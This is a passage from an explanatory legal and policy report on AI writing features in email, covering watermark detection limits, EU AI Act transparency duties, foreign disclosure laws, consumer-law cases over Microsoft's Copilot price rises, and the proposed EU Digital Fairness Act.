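where z is the number of standard deviations above chance. Suppose a watermarked text takes 70% of its tokens from the favoured half. At 200 tokens z is about 5.7, and human writing would score that high less than once in ten million texts. At 40 tokens, about the length of two sentences, z is only 2.5. A detector set at that level would wrongly flag about 57 of every 10,000 human messages of the same length, and it would still miss around half of the marked ones.

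Editing makes detection harder. If the user replaces half of the words, the favoured share falls from 70% to about 60%. For the 200-token text, z drops to 2.8, little better than the score for two unedited sentences. For the 40-token text, it drops to 1.3, which about one in ten human-written messages would reach by chance. These percentages are illustrative and real systems differ, but any detector that counts word choices will have trouble with short texts.

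A watermark also can't shift a model's word choice much when there is only one natural way to continue. After "Looking forward to hearing from", nearly every writer puts "you", and pushing the model towards another word would make the suggestion worse. The code's first draft, which an Italian banking-law site published as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), asked for ideas on marking very short texts because a mark would reduce their quality.

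An email program, unlike a chatbot in a separate window, could record that AI contributed to a message in the email's header, which already records the sender and the time. According to Freshfields, the code normally calls for two layers of marking but accepts one for free-form text, because such text cannot carry metadata (information attached to a file). An email's header can. The record would survive any amount of editing, and in a two-word reply it would be more reliable than a watermark. However, it would not show how much the AI wrote, it would be lost when somebody copied the text elsewhere, and some users would object to their software disclosing this to the recipient.

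The European Commission says that people who may be exposed to marked content must have access to the means of detecting the mark. But according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, the code allows only specialists to use less reliable detection mechanisms, such as watermark detection in free-form text. This restriction avoids many false accusations, but it also means that the aunt probably couldn't check her relative's email even if it were long enough to carry a watermark.

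### Dates and penalties

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, but no extra time for Article 50(1). Gmail's Suggested Replies, announced in January, could benefit from the delay, but a new drafting tool that reached the EU in September could not. Providers don't have to mark text that their systems generated before 2 August. Freshfields reports that signatories still have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another's. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) named the company's own watermark, SynthID, as a technology on which Google would build.

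A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. The AI Office would therefore supervise Gmail's use of Gemini, while a national authority would ordinarily supervise a product that runs on another company's model. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain, including someone who corresponds with a user of the feature.

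### Text for the public

Article 50(4) is the only one of the three duties that requires a visible label on text, and it covers only text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission treats text as published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. This excludes private correspondence, even when it is professional, as well as messages inside an organisation and posts in a small closed group on a messaging app. For example, a consultant can send a client AI-written advice on complying with the law without labelling it.

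The same email program can also produce text that needs a label. If a town council uses Copilot to write a newsletter about a planning decision and sends it to anyone who subscribes, the newsletter is very likely published. The council must then label it, unless a human has reviewed it and a named person or body takes editorial responsibility. The review must include checking the facts, not just the spelling. The exemption is lost if someone later runs the approved text through a rewriting tool that changes its substance.

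Here is how the three duties apply to seven features when the message is an ordinary email. The answers that mention 200 tokens assume the provider has signed the code.

| Feature | Telling people it is AI, 50(1) | Machine-readable marking, 50(2) | Visible label, 50(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar correction | No | No, unless it changes meaning, style or intent | No |
| One-word completion | No | No, too short | No |
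| Two-sentence completion | No, under the guidelines | Doubtful: new text, but no watermark required at this length | No |
| Suggested reply | Probably not | Doubtful, for the same reason | No |
| Draft written on instruction | Yes for the user; no for a correspondent if the user properly reviews and sends it | Yes above 200 tokens, doubtful below | No |
| Automatic thread summary | Probably not | Yes in principle, but no watermark required up to 200 tokens | No |
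| Agent that sends email | Yes, for the user and the correspondent | Yes above 200 tokens, doubtful below | No |

The Commission expressly says that providers must mark thread summaries. But usually only the user sees a summary, and the program can display "AI summary" above it, so a hidden watermark adds almost nothing until someone pastes the summary into another message.

### Disclosure laws outside the EU

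The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 50, though a false statement about who wrote a message can still be deceptive under section 5. The state law closest to the EU's marking duty is California's AI Transparency Act, which covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Its duties on providers took effect on 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. Providers must offer a free detection tool, put hidden disclosures in what their systems produce and let users add visible ones. These duties cover only images, video and audio, even though the statute's definition of a generative system includes text. Google must therefore mark a picture that Gemini makes for a Californian, but not an email it writes.

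Other state laws resemble Article 50(1). California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an automated account where software does all or nearly all of the activity, so a person's email account would not count as a bot just because an agent answered a few messages. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must say so if a consumer clearly asks. Utah's definition covers systems that work with limited or no human oversight, which probably excludes a reply that an employee reads and sends. Maine requires a notice where a business's chatbot or similar technology could lead a reasonable consumer to think they were dealing with a human. None of the three laws covers the aunt, because her relative isn't selling her anything.

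California's health care rule is more relevant to built-in features. Since January 2025, a clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters has had to say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The Commission's guidelines make the same distinction, but California's law has the advantage of specifying who must do the reviewing.

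China goes further on text than either. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require an explicit label that people can see and an implicit one in the file's metadata. The explicit label is compulsory for several kinds of service whose output might confuse the public, including writing tools that imitate a human author. For text, the provider can put the label at the beginning, middle or end, or display it in the surrounding interface. If users can copy or export the text, the resulting file must also contain the label. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must first make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

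It is uncertain how the rule applies to a completion inside an email. A notice beside the grey text might satisfy it while the user is typing, but accepting the suggestion puts the text into a message that someone else will read, much as copying would. The measures also give platforms and users duties when content is posted publicly, but these don't fit a private email.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has no exclusion for auto-completion like the one in the Commission's guidelines. A company that offers a generative AI product must tell users in advance that it relies on AI, and must indicate that the output is AI-generated. The implementing decree permits a mark that only software can read, provided that the company also tells the user at least once in text or speech. It makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name. A company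 that fails to give the advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far less than the 3% of worldwide turnover possible in the EU. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year. Because the notice goes to the user, someone who receives a message written with AI help would be told no more in Korea than in Europe.

### Whether completions should be excluded

The best argument for leaving completions out of Article 50(1) is that users already know the grey text ahead of the cursor doesn't come from a person. A notice at every pause in typing would also annoy them, and the European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often.

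This argument is only partly convincing. The burden would be small, because a company could give a single notice the first time a completion appears, an approach the Commission accepts for most interactive systems. Users may also know that a machine produced the text without knowing what kind of machine. Someone who has used Smart Compose since 2018 may think of it as a typing aid that finishes stock phrases, and not realize that its successor can propose an argument.

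A more serious difficulty is that knowing a suggestion comes from AI doesn't seem to protect people. The European Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to let people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust in it. If the Cornell researchers' specific warning about bias made no measurable difference, merely telling people that a suggestion comes from AI is unlikely to make one. Users' awareness of the AI therefore doesn't show that completions are safe.

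The Commission doesn't necessarily need to bring completions under Article 50(1). Excluding them probably does users very little harm, since a notice would probably do little good and a company that had given one might claim to have dealt with the problem. But it would be harmful for a regulator to treat the exclusion as a finding that completions are low-risk. Under the guidelines, complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful in other respects, and the Act's ban on manipulative AI applies separately.

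Unlike the people writing with AI, their correspondents don't know it was used. The warning experiments tested the writers, so they don't show that disclosure is useless to readers. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments did not know about the AI. If they had, they might have discounted some of the false impression it gave of the writer, but the experiments didn't test this. A label could also embarrass someone who uses AI because of dyslexia or a second language, and it would soon become meaningless if it appeared on every message with one accepted completion. An official who wants to help correspondents would therefore do better to start with long drafts and with messages that nobody has read before sending.

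## Judging what customers were told about price and alternatives

Consumer law covers what customers are told about an AI feature's price and whether they can keep the product without it, which a notice that the feature uses AI leaves out. Regulators in Australia, Italy and the UK are now asking about both in the case of Microsoft 365. Microsoft added Copilot to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, the home versions of its office suite, in Australia in October 2024 and worldwide the following January. It also raised the price. No court or regulator had yet found that Microsoft broke the law in doing so when the British investigation, the newest of the three, opened in July 2026.

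### What Microsoft told its subscribers

The Australian case has produced the fullest account of what customers were told. On 27 October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which sets out the claim, concerns a blog post and two emails. In the blog post, published on 31 October 2024, Microsoft announced that it was adding Copilot to the two plans and that existing subscribers would pay more from their next renewal. It then emailed about 2.7 million subscribers on automatic renewal at least 30 days before their renewal date, and again seven days before.

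In both emails, Microsoft told subscribers that it would charge them the new price unless they cancelled. The first email added that they could also avoid the new price by turning off recurring billing. Neither email mentioned the Classic plan, which kept the old features at the old price without Copilot. The blog post and Microsoft's online shop didn't mention it either. To find Classic, a subscriber had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

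Microsoft does not dispute the wording of the emails, the price rises, or the absence of Classic from both the emails and the blog post, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), a summary of the defence by the Australian law firm Maddocks. The parties disagree about what the omission of Classic meant.

The price rises were steep for a household subscription. The Australian figures below come from the ACCC and the British ones from GRC Report's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft Over Copilot Subscription Changes*.

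| Plan and billing | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Rise | Extra per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Personal, yearly | A$109 | A$159 | 45.9% | A$50 |
| Australia, Personal, monthly | A$11 | A$16 | 45.5% | A$60 |
| Australia, Family, yearly | A$139 | A$179 | 28.8% | A$40 |
| Australia, Family, monthly | A$14 | A$18 | 28.6% | A$48 |
| UK, Personal, yearly | £59.99 | £84.99 | 41.7% | £25 |
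| UK, Family, yearly | £79.99 | £104.99 | 31.3% | £25 |

### The Australian claim and Microsoft's defence

The ACCC alleges that Microsoft made three false or misleading statements, partly in words and partly by not mentioning the Classic plan: that subscribers had to accept Copilot to keep their subscription, that they had to pay more to keep it, and that their only choices were to do both or cancel. Separating the claim about Copilot from the claim about price helps the ACCC, because a court could accept that Copilot was an ordinary software update and still find that Microsoft misled people about having to pay for it.

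Two sections of the Australian Consumer Law matter most here. Section 18 bans misleading or deceptive conduct in general. Section 29 bans particular false representations, including those about price, whether someone needs a product, and conditions or rights. Only section 29 carries financial penalties. Neither requires proof that the company meant to mislead. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid Classic because it knew many consumers were sceptical of Copilot, but proof of intent would mainly affect the size of a penalty.

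Under Australian law, a company can mislead customers by staying silent about something likely to affect their decision if they would reasonably expect to be told. The court considers the overall impression on an ordinary, reasonable consumer, giving most weight to the dominant message. This test seems to favour the ACCC. Microsoft's emails left out a way to keep the same features and save A$40 or more a year, which would matter to many people deciding whether to renew. Someone told that the price will rise unless they cancel will also probably conclude that they can't keep the old price.

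Microsoft's broadest answer is that subscribers expect software to change, and that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model". That explains why Microsoft added Copilot but, as Maddocks points out, not why the emails left out Classic.

Microsoft has a better argument when it describes Classic as a retention offer, made temporarily to people who were already leaving. Companies often give departing customers unadvertised deals, and consumer law doesn't generally require them to tell everyone, since the deal would then become the ordinary price. Microsoft also says Classic was a lesser product, because it would receive no further AI features and would eventually end. But a typical retention offer is a discount on the customer's current price, whereas Classic let people keep their existing features at the same price. Most subscribers would see that as turning down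 the change. The emails also appeared to set out the available choices, which gave readers reason to think there were no others.

Microsoft also relies on a line in the first email inviting people to learn how to manage their subscription, "including how to cancel". A reader who didn't want to cancel had little reason to follow it.

In January 2025 Microsoft published a blog post and a support article explaining that existing subscribers could move to Classic for a limited time. But the first renewals at the higher price came around the end of November 2024, so for some weeks subscribers paid it before Microsoft had published either. Those who renewed later could in principle have found the information, but a support article does little to correct an email sent to every subscriber. Subscribers could also turn Copilot off from January, but doing so did not remove the extra charge.

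Microsoft's Australian subsidiary also argues in its defence that it only resells the subscriptions and that its American parent wrote the emails. If this defence succeeds, it will have more effect on which company pays than on whether the emails misled anyone.

Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft (2025) apologised to Australian subscribers, conceding that it "could have been clearer" about Classic, the plan without AI. It offered people who received its email and switched to Classic by the end of 2025 a refund of the price difference, starting from their first renewal after 30 November 2024. Willing (2025), in *Microsoft’s Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action*, reported problems with the refunds on the day the offer began. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes to 365 users over confusing software tiers* reported that customers in New Zealand received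 a similar statement.

The apology isn't a legal admission that Microsoft misled anyone, and Maddocks' *Hidden Choices* (2025) reports that the refund offer was not a settlement. But the new email is awkward for Microsoft. It listed both plans, with their prices, as option 1 and option 2, which shows how easily the first email could have done the same.

As of July 2026, Microsoft had filed its defence and the court had given no judgment. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle to persuade the court that Classic was too different, or too niche, to mention. That seems right based on the published documents, although the firm was relying on the written claims rather than tested evidence.

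### What the silence may have cost

The ACCC defines the loss as the price difference paid by people who would have switched to Classic if they had known about it. Over a year, that is

$$L = N \times p \times d$$

where N is the number of subscribers, p is the share who would have chosen Classic, and d is the yearly price difference. If all 2.7 million paid annually and all of them would have chosen Classic, L would be between A$108 million (everyone on Family, at A$40) and A$135 million (everyone on Personal, at A$50). Monthly payers lose more, so the absolute ceiling is A$162 million. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* mentions a reported figure of up to A$175 million in refunds. This works out at about A$65 each, or 13 months of overpayment on a monthly Personal plan, so it may simply cover a slightly longer period.

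The true figure must be lower because p is certainly less than one. Some subscribers wanted Copilot, and others would have paid to keep receiving new features. Many people don't change plans even when they know they could save money. Some subscribers did find Classic. Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says* describes users telling one another to start cancelling so that the offer would appear. If, for illustration, 30% would have switched, the yearly loss for annual payers would be A$32 million to A$41 million. The refunds reduce people's overall losses but don't change what Microsoft told them in 2024.

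The number of people who accepted the refund offer would be useful, if rough, evidence about p because Microsoft had by then told them directly about Classic. A refund of past payments makes switching more attractive than it was at renewal, while a deadline, an unread email or a faulty refund page would reduce the number who switched. The calculation also leaves out people who cancelled because they thought they had no cheaper option. They paid nothing extra but lost a product they might have kept at A$109.

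The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit obtained or, if the court can't determine the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach period. For a benefit of A$135 million, the maximum would be A$405 million. The court decides the actual penalty, which can be lower.

### The British and Italian investigations

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its investigation on 27 July 2026 and announced it two days later. It is examining whether Microsoft's messages before renewal misled customers, and whether they had the key information about the plans and the difference in cost, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). The CMA has made no finding. It planned to gather evidence until December and publish an update by the end of the year.

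*CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Slaughter and May, describes how the change worked in the UK. From January 2025, existing subscribers received Copilot at no extra cost until their current subscription period ended. Microsoft then moved them automatically to the more expensive plan unless they chose another plan or cancelled. They could also switch to Classic for a limited time.

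British law on omissions closely follows the EU Directive. Both apply a general test of what the average consumer needs to know, and both list information that a company must always give when it invites someone to buy, such as the product's main characteristics and total price. Neither list includes cheaper plans from the same company, so the CMA will probably have to show that people needed to know about Classic in this context. The difference of £25 a year, for features that a subscriber may never have asked for, would help show this.

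Microsoft may have a somewhat better defence in the UK than in Australia, because the British change came in the same month as the blog post that mentioned Classic. But under the Directive, information given elsewhere helps a company mainly when the medium it used had limited space or time. That might excuse leaving Classic out of a text message, but an email has enough room to mention it.

The CMA's power to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover covers only conduct since April 2025, but many annual subscribers renewed after that date. According to TLT's *CMA launches consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions* (2026), the CMA has already used the power against Marks Electrical, an appliance retailer that automatically opted customers in to extra charges. In an earlier CMA case about Xbox subscription renewals, Microsoft gave formal undertakings to treat customers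 more fairly and offered some of them refunds. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) concerns a separate competition inquiry, in which the CMA proposed in October to give Microsoft's business software a special regulatory status.

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced its investigation on 26 June, a month before the British one, and its suspicions go further. It thinks Microsoft may have given the information in fragments, without making it clear enough that the subscription now included Copilot and Designer, an AI image tool. Australian subscribers almost certainly knew that AI was involved, even if they didn't know they could refuse it. If Italian subscribers didn't know, they may not have understood what the extra money was for. According to the Authority, Microsoft also seems to have moved them to the more expensive plan unless they withdrew.

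The Authority also suspects Microsoft of an aggressive practice, on the ground that the way it communicated the information appears to have unduly limited people's choice. Undue influence is the only plausible basis for this charge under the Directive, and it requires a company to exploit a position of power to apply pressure. The Authority could argue that people who keep years of documents in Microsoft's software can't easily leave. That seems harder to prove than a misleading omission, because scattered or unclear information doesn't in itself put pressure on anyone. But the charge could succeed even if the emails were accurate. The ACCC could not bring an equivalent charge because, as Maddocks noted in November 2025, Australia did not then prohibit unfair practices as such.

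Italian law allows fines of up to €10 million in an ordinary national case, and up to 4% of turnover in the countries concerned if EU authorities act together. The difference is large for a company of Microsoft's size, so a purely Italian decision might matter more for the changes it orders than for the fine. *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* (Calatayud, 2026) reports that Microsoft has said it is committed to complying with Italian consumer law and will cooperate.

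### The same facts under American law

TLT's review of parallel cases abroad lists the Australian and Italian actions against Microsoft, but its only American case is against Adobe. An American case over Microsoft 365 would probably begin with deception under section 5 of the FTC Act. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC treated half-truths as deception and most pure silence as a question of unfairness. A half-truth is a statement that leaves out what people need to understand it correctly. If American subscribers received emails like the Australian ones, the omission of Classic would look like a half-truth. It would very likely be material too, since the FTC presumes that information about cost affects what people buy.

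Getting refunds for customers would be harder. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) that the FTC could not use section 13(b) of the FTC Act, its usual route, to obtain refunds in federal court. For a plain section 5 violation, the FTC now has to win an administrative case first and then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

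The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), passed in 2010, lets the FTC obtain refunds more quickly and allows civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It applies to online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges, as with automatic renewal. The seller must disclose all material terms clearly before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

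ROSCA doesn't fit these facts especially well. Subscribers had given Microsoft their card details before Copilot joined the plans, when the terms they saw may have been perfectly accurate. The FTC would need to argue that consent to renew at the old price did not extend to a much higher price for a changed product. Microsoft would reply that its terms allowed price changes and that it gave notice. Nor does one page with an offer on it make cancelling difficult. (Without that page, in fact, Australians would have had even less chance of finding Classic.)

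The statute fit the Adobe case more naturally. The government alleged that Adobe hid a fee for ending an annual plan early and made cancelling difficult. TLT reports that Adobe settled for $150 million, but a settlement isn't a finding either. The allegations also differ, since Microsoft is accused of hiding a cheaper way for customers to keep subscribing.

### What subscription rules would add

Legislators have recently written more detailed rules for subscriptions, but most of these rules deal with price and cancellation. California requires companies to tell customers about a price change 7 to 30 days before it takes effect and explain how to cancel. The UK's new regime for subscription contracts begins in January 2027, earlier than businesses had expected. TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* notes that the requirements have not changed. Withers' *Subscription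 contracts* explains that companies will have to send reminders giving the date and amount of the next payment, how later payments could differ and how to cancel.

Microsoft's Australian emails gave subscribers much of that information. A company could therefore send a reminder that meets these requirements and still not mention a cheaper plan, so the general law on omissions will still be needed. The British regime should also help by giving a cooling-off period to people whose subscription renews for a year or more. Someone who first notices the increase on a bank statement could cancel and recover most of the money.

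The EU has also concentrated on how customers leave contracts. Since 19 June 2026, companies that sell online have had to provide an easily found function for withdrawing from a contract, available throughout the withdrawal period, according to Mondaq's *UK subscriptions rules set to be delayed to autumn 2026*. That period is normally 14 days from the original purchase. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Sofatutor* (2023) that a properly informed customer does not generally get a second withdrawal period when a free trial becomes a paid subscription. Long-standing Microsoft subscribers would therefore probably gain little from the new function. The planned Digital Fairness Act may bring further rules on renewals.

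### What these cases can't reach

The claims against Microsoft depend on its having offered Classic, a cheaper plan without Copilot. If it had offered no such plan, subscribers really could only have accepted the new price or cancelled. The law on omissions punishes a company for hiding an alternative but doesn't require it to offer one. A cautious company might therefore decide that it is safest not to offer a cheaper plan, which would leave its customers worse off than Microsoft's were. Competition law governs whether a powerful company may sell its software only with the AI included.

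The claims also depend on price. If Microsoft had added Copilot at no extra charge, nobody would have overpaid, and Microsoft would have had no increase to explain in its emails. Google's free drafting tool in personal Gmail accounts does not raise this issue. These cases also do not cover businesses. The ACCC's case is limited to the two home plans, although many firms also pay for office software that now includes AI.

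The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 applies even when a feature is free. A company that changes a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised must have a valid reason stated in the contract, make the change at no extra cost, and inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for the consumer, they can end the contract within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The directive also protects people who provide personal data instead of money, so it can cover a free email account. But the consumer would have to show that an unwanted writing tool made the service worse, and the right to end the contract is of little use to someone who has used the same email address for 15 years.

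## Judging default settings and suggestions that steer people

A company can describe an AI feature accurately, charge nothing for it and still push people into using it. It can switch the feature on without asking, make the off switch hard to find, or keep prompting people who have said no. The suggestions can also favour the company's own products, an advertiser or a viewpoint. If nobody has said anything false, the law on misleading statements is little help, and a regulator has to show that the conduct is unfair in itself.

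Users have made several of these complaints about real products. In 2025, WhatsApp added a Meta AI button to its main screen in Europe, and users could not remove it. Earlier that year, some iPhone and Mac users reported that an update had turned Apple Intelligence back on after they had turned it off. Gmail's "smart features" setting then also controlled older conveniences, such as sorting mail into tabs, so people who switched it off to avoid AI lost those too.

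### Defaults under the EU's general test

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers anything a trader does that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Choosing a default for Gmail is part of supplying it, so the Directive applies. The regulator must prove both parts of the general test, a lack of professional diligence and a material distortion of consumers' economic behaviour.

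A regulator can judge a company's diligence by comparing it with its rivals. WhatsApp's AI tools are off by default, which shows that it is practical to ask users before turning such tools on. But the Directive refers to honest market practice, and Google and Microsoft can say that switching on new features by default is normal in their industry. They would find it harder to defend a setting that resets after a user changes it. A company has probably been diligent if it fixes such a fault quickly, but probably not if it lets the fault recur after complaints.

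Material distortion means appreciably impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Suppose 90% of users keep a drafting tool that is on by default, but only 40% turn it on when a neutral screen asks them. The default determines the outcome for half of all users. Many of them may not care either way, so this doesn't prove that the default impaired anyone's ability to decide. Evidence that users had looked for the off switch and given up would be a much stronger sign of impairment.

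The hardest part of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's test to apply is the transactional decision. The term covers decisions about whether or not to buy, pay for or keep a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice added decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive extends the term to continuing to use a service.

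Accepting a suggested sentence is usually not a transactional decision, because someone who presses Tab to finish "Looking forward to hearing from you" is deciding what to tell another person. A court is unlikely to accept a regulator's argument that each acceptance is also a decision to keep using the service, since the same reasoning would apply to every word typed in Gmail. The decision to keep the feature, or the whole program, is more likely to qualify, though a user who never noticed the setting has not clearly decided anything.

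Suggested text that concerns a purchase is a different case. If a plumber emails a quote and the user taps a suggested reply that accepts it, the user has made a transactional decision. But that decision is about the plumber's services, which Google has not promoted unless the plumber paid for the suggestion or Google gains from it in some other way.

The law is much stricter when a default costs money. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled on SIM cards that Wind Tre and Vodafone had sold in Italy with internet and voicemail services already active. Customers paid for using these services unless they had asked to have them turned off. The Court held that if the companies had not told buyers about the services and their cost, this was inertia selling, which means demanding payment for something the customer did not request. Inertia selling is on the Directive's blacklist of practices that are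 always unfair, so the regulator need not prove distortion, but the ban applies only to demands for payment and so doesn't cover a free drafting tool.

The blacklist also bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, email or other remote media. In *StWL* (2021), the Court applied this ban to advertisements that looked like emails in a free inbox, if they appeared often enough and the user had not consented. Repeated pop-ups for a paid AI plan could well qualify. Prompts to try a free feature are a weaker case, though many eventually lead to a paid plan.

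The UK kept this general test when it rewrote its consumer law in 2024, so British regulators face much the same questions.

### Suggestions that sell something

Under the Directive, a trader who hides the commercial intent of a practice commits a misleading omission unless the intent is clear from the context. The blacklist includes paid promotion disguised as editorial content and paid placement in search results without clear disclosure. An assistant that recommended a plumber because the plumber had paid would therefore need to disclose the payment.

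Paid text in a suggested reply would be worse than an ordinary hidden advertisement. In a hypothetical case, the aunt asks where to buy the cake, and Gmail suggests a reply naming a bakery that has paid Google. A label beside the suggestion would inform the user but would disappear when the message was sent, so the aunt would read the advertisement as her relative's personal recommendation. She decides whether to buy from the bakery, so here the Directive could protect her too.

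Google might answer that it only carried somebody else's advertisement. In *RLvS* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the Directive could not be used against a newspaper publisher over sponsored articles that promoted other companies' products. The bakery would still be responsible for its own advertising. Google's position would differ from the publisher's because its software would have written the promotion and offered it as the user's own words.

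Labelling an advertisement in an inbox doesn't always make it lawful, either. In September 2025 France's data protection authority fined Google €325 million, partly for placing advertisements among the emails in Gmail without users' consent. The decision was based on the rules for direct marketing by email, which require consent even for advertising that people can recognise.

Suggestions that favour the company's own products are harder to judge. If Gmail proposes "Shall we talk on Google Meet?", most users will realise who benefits, and many will find the suggestion convenient. The main objection is that rivals such as Zoom lose business, which is a matter for competition law.

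In the United States, hidden advertising is a form of deception, so the FTC doesn't need to use its unfairness test. In *The Luring Test*, a 2023 blog post on generative AI, FTC staff wrote that people should know when an AI product is steering them towards a particular business because of a commercial relationship. The post isn't binding, but it applies the FTC's long-standing position that people must be able to recognise advertising.

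A completion that favours a political viewpoint may affect what the user believes, but it sells nothing and rarely affects an economic decision. Consumer law in Europe and the United States therefore barely covers it.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (COM(2026) 1100), which would apply directly in every member state without national implementing laws. The Act would keep the Directive's general test, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices and its blacklist, and add more specific duties in a new chapter on "digital fairness".

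None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls 12 months short for a law that would require companies to redesign their interfaces.

Here is how the proposal would probably treat the main kinds of conduct.

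| Conduct | Most relevant rule | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Free drafting tool switched on by default | Ban on manipulative interfaces, Article 10 | Not to the default alone |
| Off switch buried in menus | Article 10 and the new blacklist | Probably |
| Setting that resets after an update | Article 10 | Probably, unless it is an isolated fault |
| Repeated prompts after the user has refused | New blacklist | Very likely |
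| Paid recommendation in a suggested reply | Existing rules on hidden advertising | Probably |
| Agent that accepts a plumber's quote | Rules on automated systems, Article 26 | Yes, if a trader supplies the agent to consumers |
| Completion that favours a political view | None | Generally no |

Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces designed or operated "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but only for online platforms, a category that generally excludes email and private messaging. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. This wider scope is probably the proposal's most important change for Gmail and Outlook.

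The blacklist would grow to 62 practices, including ten dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure people. Among these, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) lists presenting refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also lists repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. A company that kept asking a user to turn Copilot back on would clearly risk breaching the item on repeated attempts. A company whose update turned it back on might not breach that item, because it would have reversed the decision without asking. The regulator would then have to rely on Article 10.

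Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, mentions pre-ticked add-ons as another blacklisted trap. A free tool built into a program the customer already has is unlikely to count as an add-on, even if it is on by default, because an add-on is normally an extra that the customer buys.

The proposal would also settle part of the argument about transactional decisions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that Article 3(3) makes continuing to use a service a transactional decision. Until now, this has been only the European Commission's interpretation of the Directive. A regulator could then focus on whether a hidden switch had kept people using a feature. Accepting one suggested sentence would probably still fall outside the definition, for the same reason as today.

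Articles 17 and 29 would not cover most built-in AI features, although both look relevant to AI assistants. Article 17 would require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. A chatbot designed to keep people talking might qualify, but a tool that finishes sentences or shortens an email thread almost certainly would not, because it saves time. Article 29 bans conduct that undermines the new chapter's duties. It would stop a company from hiding an off switch that Article 17 requires, but it wouldn't require one for text completion.

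Article 26 covers "automated systems", software that can take actions with legal effects for its user, such as entering into contracts. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, consumers would have to choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price, or let the agent act alone. An email agent could enter into a contract by replying "yes" to a quote, so a consumer version of Microsoft's Cowork might need to offer this choice, though a version that only businesses can buy would not.

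The same article has the proposal's strictest rule on commercial steering. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose to let it act alone. Legal 500 notes that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore work without interruption, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask. But the rule covers only contracts that an agent proposes, so a suggested reply that recommends the bakery to an aunt would fall only under the general rules on hidden advertising. Parliament could close this gap by extending the disclosure duty to any text that a company is paid to suggest.

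Article 12 would add a narrower protection by banning advertising targeted through profiling with sensitive data, such as health information. For example, a company could not build a profile from someone's emails about an illness and use it to insert a promotion for a treatment.

Breaching any duty in the new chapter would automatically count as unfair, so regulators would not also have to prove a lack of diligence or a distortion. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the European Commission could itself investigate certain EU-wide infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

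### The argument over off switches

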